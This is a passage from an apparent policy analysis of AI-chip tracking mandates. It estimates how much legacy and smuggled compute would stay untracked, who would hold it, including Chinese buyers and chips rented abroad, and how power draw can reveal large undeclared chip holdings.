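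Falling shipments and long chip lifetimes occur together only when supply fails. An ordinary investment bust is unlikely to produce both, because owners would retire chips sooner.

A war or blockade around Taiwan is the clearest way that untracked compute could take longer to become small. It would cut deliveries of new chips and make every working chip worth maintaining. It would probably also lower the share of new chips that are tracked, since a larger share of them would come from Chinese makers that don't rely on Taiwanese factories.

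## Who holds the untracked remainder

Even without a war, a low untracked share can be a large amount of compute. If the total stock grows by a steady factor of 2.5 a year, every new chip is tracked and no old chips are retired, the 10% left untracked after two and a half years is all the compute that existed when the mandate took effect. On the central path, that is 125 million H100e out of 1,250 million.

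The legacy stock is more than six times the compute the whole world had at the end of 2025. Meta's Hyperion, the largest data centre due to be running on 1 January 2028, should hold 3.7 million H100e, so the legacy stock would fill 34 data centres of that size. If the largest data centre then grew as fast as the world total, it would hold about 37 million H100e two and a half years later, and the untracked chips would still fill more than three of that size. In the central case, too, the amount of untracked compute hardly changes before 2033.

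This amount changes in proportion to any error in the estimated world stock, and the published totals don't quite agree. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 large data centres, running or under construction, with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Those two numbers imply a world total of 44 million H100e, well above the 32 million that the growth paths start from, and would raise the legacy stock to about 170 million. But the 27% probably counts only sites already running, since 27% of 32 million is 8.6 million, close to the 7.9 million that Epoch AI's own table gives for the 28 sites above 100,000 H100e.

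### Owners who buy and owners who don't

A world average is a poor guide to any one owner, so the table follows four owners who each have 1 million H100e of untracked chips on mandate day.

| What the owner does next | Untracked share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Untracked compute after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year with tracked chips, scraps nothing | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 1 million H100e |
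| Stays the same size, replaces 20% of its chips a year with tracked ones | 80% | 51% | 33% | 0.33 million |
| Buys nothing, keeps everything running | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 million |
| Adds 200,000 H100e of untracked chips a year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 million |

The fast-growing owner's untracked share falls to 1%, but that owner still has as many untracked chips as the one who bought nothing. The owner who only replaces old chips has a much higher untracked share than the fast-growing owner but a third as many untracked chips.

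Suppose that when the mandate takes effect, fast-growing owners hold 97% of the world's compute and owners who buy nothing more hold 3%. Five years later, only about 1% of the world's compute is untracked, but everything held by the owners who bought nothing is still untracked. The worldwide share is close to the fast-growing owners' share because they hold nearly all of the compute.

Owners who can't buy new chips also have the most reason to repair old ones. If their chips last nine years on average and everyone else's last five, their share of the legacy stock rises from 3% on mandate day to 10% five years later.

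### Who owned the compute at the end of 2025

The most detailed ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and its methodology. The amounts below are those estimates applied to a world stock of 20 million H100e.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9 | 46% |
| Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips | 1.1 | just over 5% |
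| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.3 | 17% |

Most of the legacy stock would therefore belong to five American companies that are buying new chips as fast as they can get them. The last row matters more for smuggling, but it is the one we know least about, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. It includes dozens of small cloud companies and the computing projects that governments outside the United States promote. Most smuggled chips appear to pass through server assemblers or small cloud companies in Asia, so they would also fall in this row. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the row.

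The 5% for China is about half the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records. The ownership figure includes Huawei's output and Nvidia's and AMD's official sales to mainland customers, but not smuggled chips. Customs records show where chips arrive, whoever sold them. Adding the median estimate of smuggled compute, about 3% of the world's stock, to the 5% gives between 8% and 9%, so smuggling probably accounts for most of the gap. The customs figures also run to mid-2026, and both estimates have errors.

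Smuggled chips can plausibly appear in Chinese customs data because selling them inside China is legal, even though smuggling them breaks US law, so importers have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Trading partners' records often disagree for innocent reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. At the prices in the Super Micro indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e.

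China also has a larger share of the world's AI chips than of its AI compute. 何 reports that it has about 18% of the chips by number, because it relies more on weaker chips. An inspectorate planning visits would face nearly twice as much work there as the compute share implies.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This matches the count in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which also compares its results with two earlier models, one by CNAS and one by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk.

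| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The units are easy to confuse, since ChinaTalk's 452,000 is an amount of compute and Epoch AI's 466,000 is a number of chips.

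Epoch AI makes its estimate in two ways. One starts from the roughly 282,000 H100e of chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. Epoch AI discounts this total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have found about 25% of all smuggling, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100e.

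For the second estimate, the analysts start from the black market inside China. They multiply the number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then add an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. Blending the two estimates gives 660,000.

The detection rate is the weakest input. If investigators had found 10% of the smuggling instead of 25%, the estimate from missing chips would be 2.5 times as high, and if they had found 80%, it would be less than a third as high. The agreement between the three models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS method for its black-market estimate. Juniewicz's trade data is a more independent check.

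Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about 90% of the alleged compute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, it could find only about 86,000 of them, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by almost 40%. Epoch AI had already allowed for this by letting the Megaspeed figure go as low as zero.

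Other evidence since April suggests the estimate may be too low. Grunewald relays a report in The Information in which two people said a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That alone would be half of Epoch AI's count for the two years, although it is unclear how much the shipments overlap with known cases.

Public records confirm only a tiny part of this. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 diverted shipments in trade data, worth $13.4 million, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. The combined $15.1 million is about 0.6% of the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

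### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Remote access means that a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre abroad. This is generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

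The estimate is plausible on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. China then had about 1.2 million H100e that it had bought legally or made itself. Smuggled and rented chips would have to total about 1.1 million H100e to make up almost half of the total, and about 450,000 of those would have to be rented. The 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed would be about 190,000 H100e if they were the same mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing chips, so Megaspeed alone could have supplied a large part of the rented compute that the estimate requires.

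A tracking mandate would do little about rented chips. A chip whose ping responses show that it is in Malaysia, as its owner declared, counts as tracked even if Alibaba is using it. Only a record of who uses each chip would reveal Alibaba's use, and the June 2026 amendment leaves that record optional.

### Who would hold the remainder in 2032

The table combines ownership shares with the central case to give a rough picture of who holds untracked compute later. It assumes that the five large American companies hold 71% of the legacy stock on mandate day and that 10% of it is in China. It also assumes that everyone's old chips wear out at the same rate and that all Chinese-designed chips stay in China.

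| Untracked compute (million H100e) | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips of the five American companies | 87 | 43 |
| Old chips in China | 12 | 6 |
| Everyone else's old chips | 23 | 12 |
| Chinese-designed chips delivered since mandate day | 0 | 35 |
| American-designed chips that never come under working checks | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 122 | 120 |

China's share of untracked compute would rise from a tenth to about a third. It would then hold about 41 million H100e of untracked chips, twice the world's entire stock at the end of 2025 but little more than 3% of the world's stock at that point. Most of these would be chips that an American mandate could never have reached.

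China's share of the untracked total depends heavily on Chinese chipmakers keeping their 3% of world production. If they fell to 1%, as Huawei might without foreign memory, China would hold about 18 million H100e, or a fifth of the total.

### When a small share is good enough

If the main concern is who builds the most capable models, a small untracked share is a good reason to stop worrying about old chips. Smuggled compute was about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and the same chips would be 0.5% of it on mandate day. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to significantly narrow the gap with the five American cloud companies. Even the top of its range, 1.6 million H100e, is 11% of what those companies own. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a frontier run in early 2028 would occupy 660,000 H100e for about two years.

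The right measure for this concern is the untracked compute that one rival could gather, weighted by its usefulness for frontier work and divided by the leading developer's compute. The untracked share of the world's compute is only a rough substitute. It overstates the danger as long as most untracked chips belong to companies like Google and Microsoft, because it counts their old chips as if the rival could use them.

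However, a small share of a large total can give one determined holder plenty of compute, and a tracking mandate exists to find such holders. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 3% of the world's new compute in 2024 and almost 4% in 2025. If smuggled chips were still 3% of the stock on mandate day, they would total 3.75 million H100e, about as much as Hyperion is due to hold.

How much a given untracked share of the world's AI compute matters depends on how many people hold the chips. If 1,000 buyers held equal amounts, each would have 3,750 H100e and would need more than six years to repeat the Grok 4 training run. A single company with all the chips in one well-connected cluster could repeat it in under three days, and could complete an early-2028 frontier run in about four months.

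Reports from the Chinese black market suggest that holdings are mostly scattered, with typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. But the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases involve tens of thousands of chips passing through one company.

Finding a determined holder therefore requires counting each holder's compute in H100e and comparing it with what the feared activity would need. For export enforcement, the share of diverted chips that investigators detect is also more useful than the share of the world's compute that they track. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible and that the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings.

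Electricity use can help find large chip holdings that predate the mandate. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, work out at 864 H100e per megawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, 3.75 million H100e would draw more than four gigawatts, which is very hard to hide. Grunewald uses similar reasoning about OBON, a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Running them would take over 100 megawatts, and Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. This check works even for chips with no tracking feature, but a holding of 3,750 H100e needs only about four megawatts and would be easy to miss.
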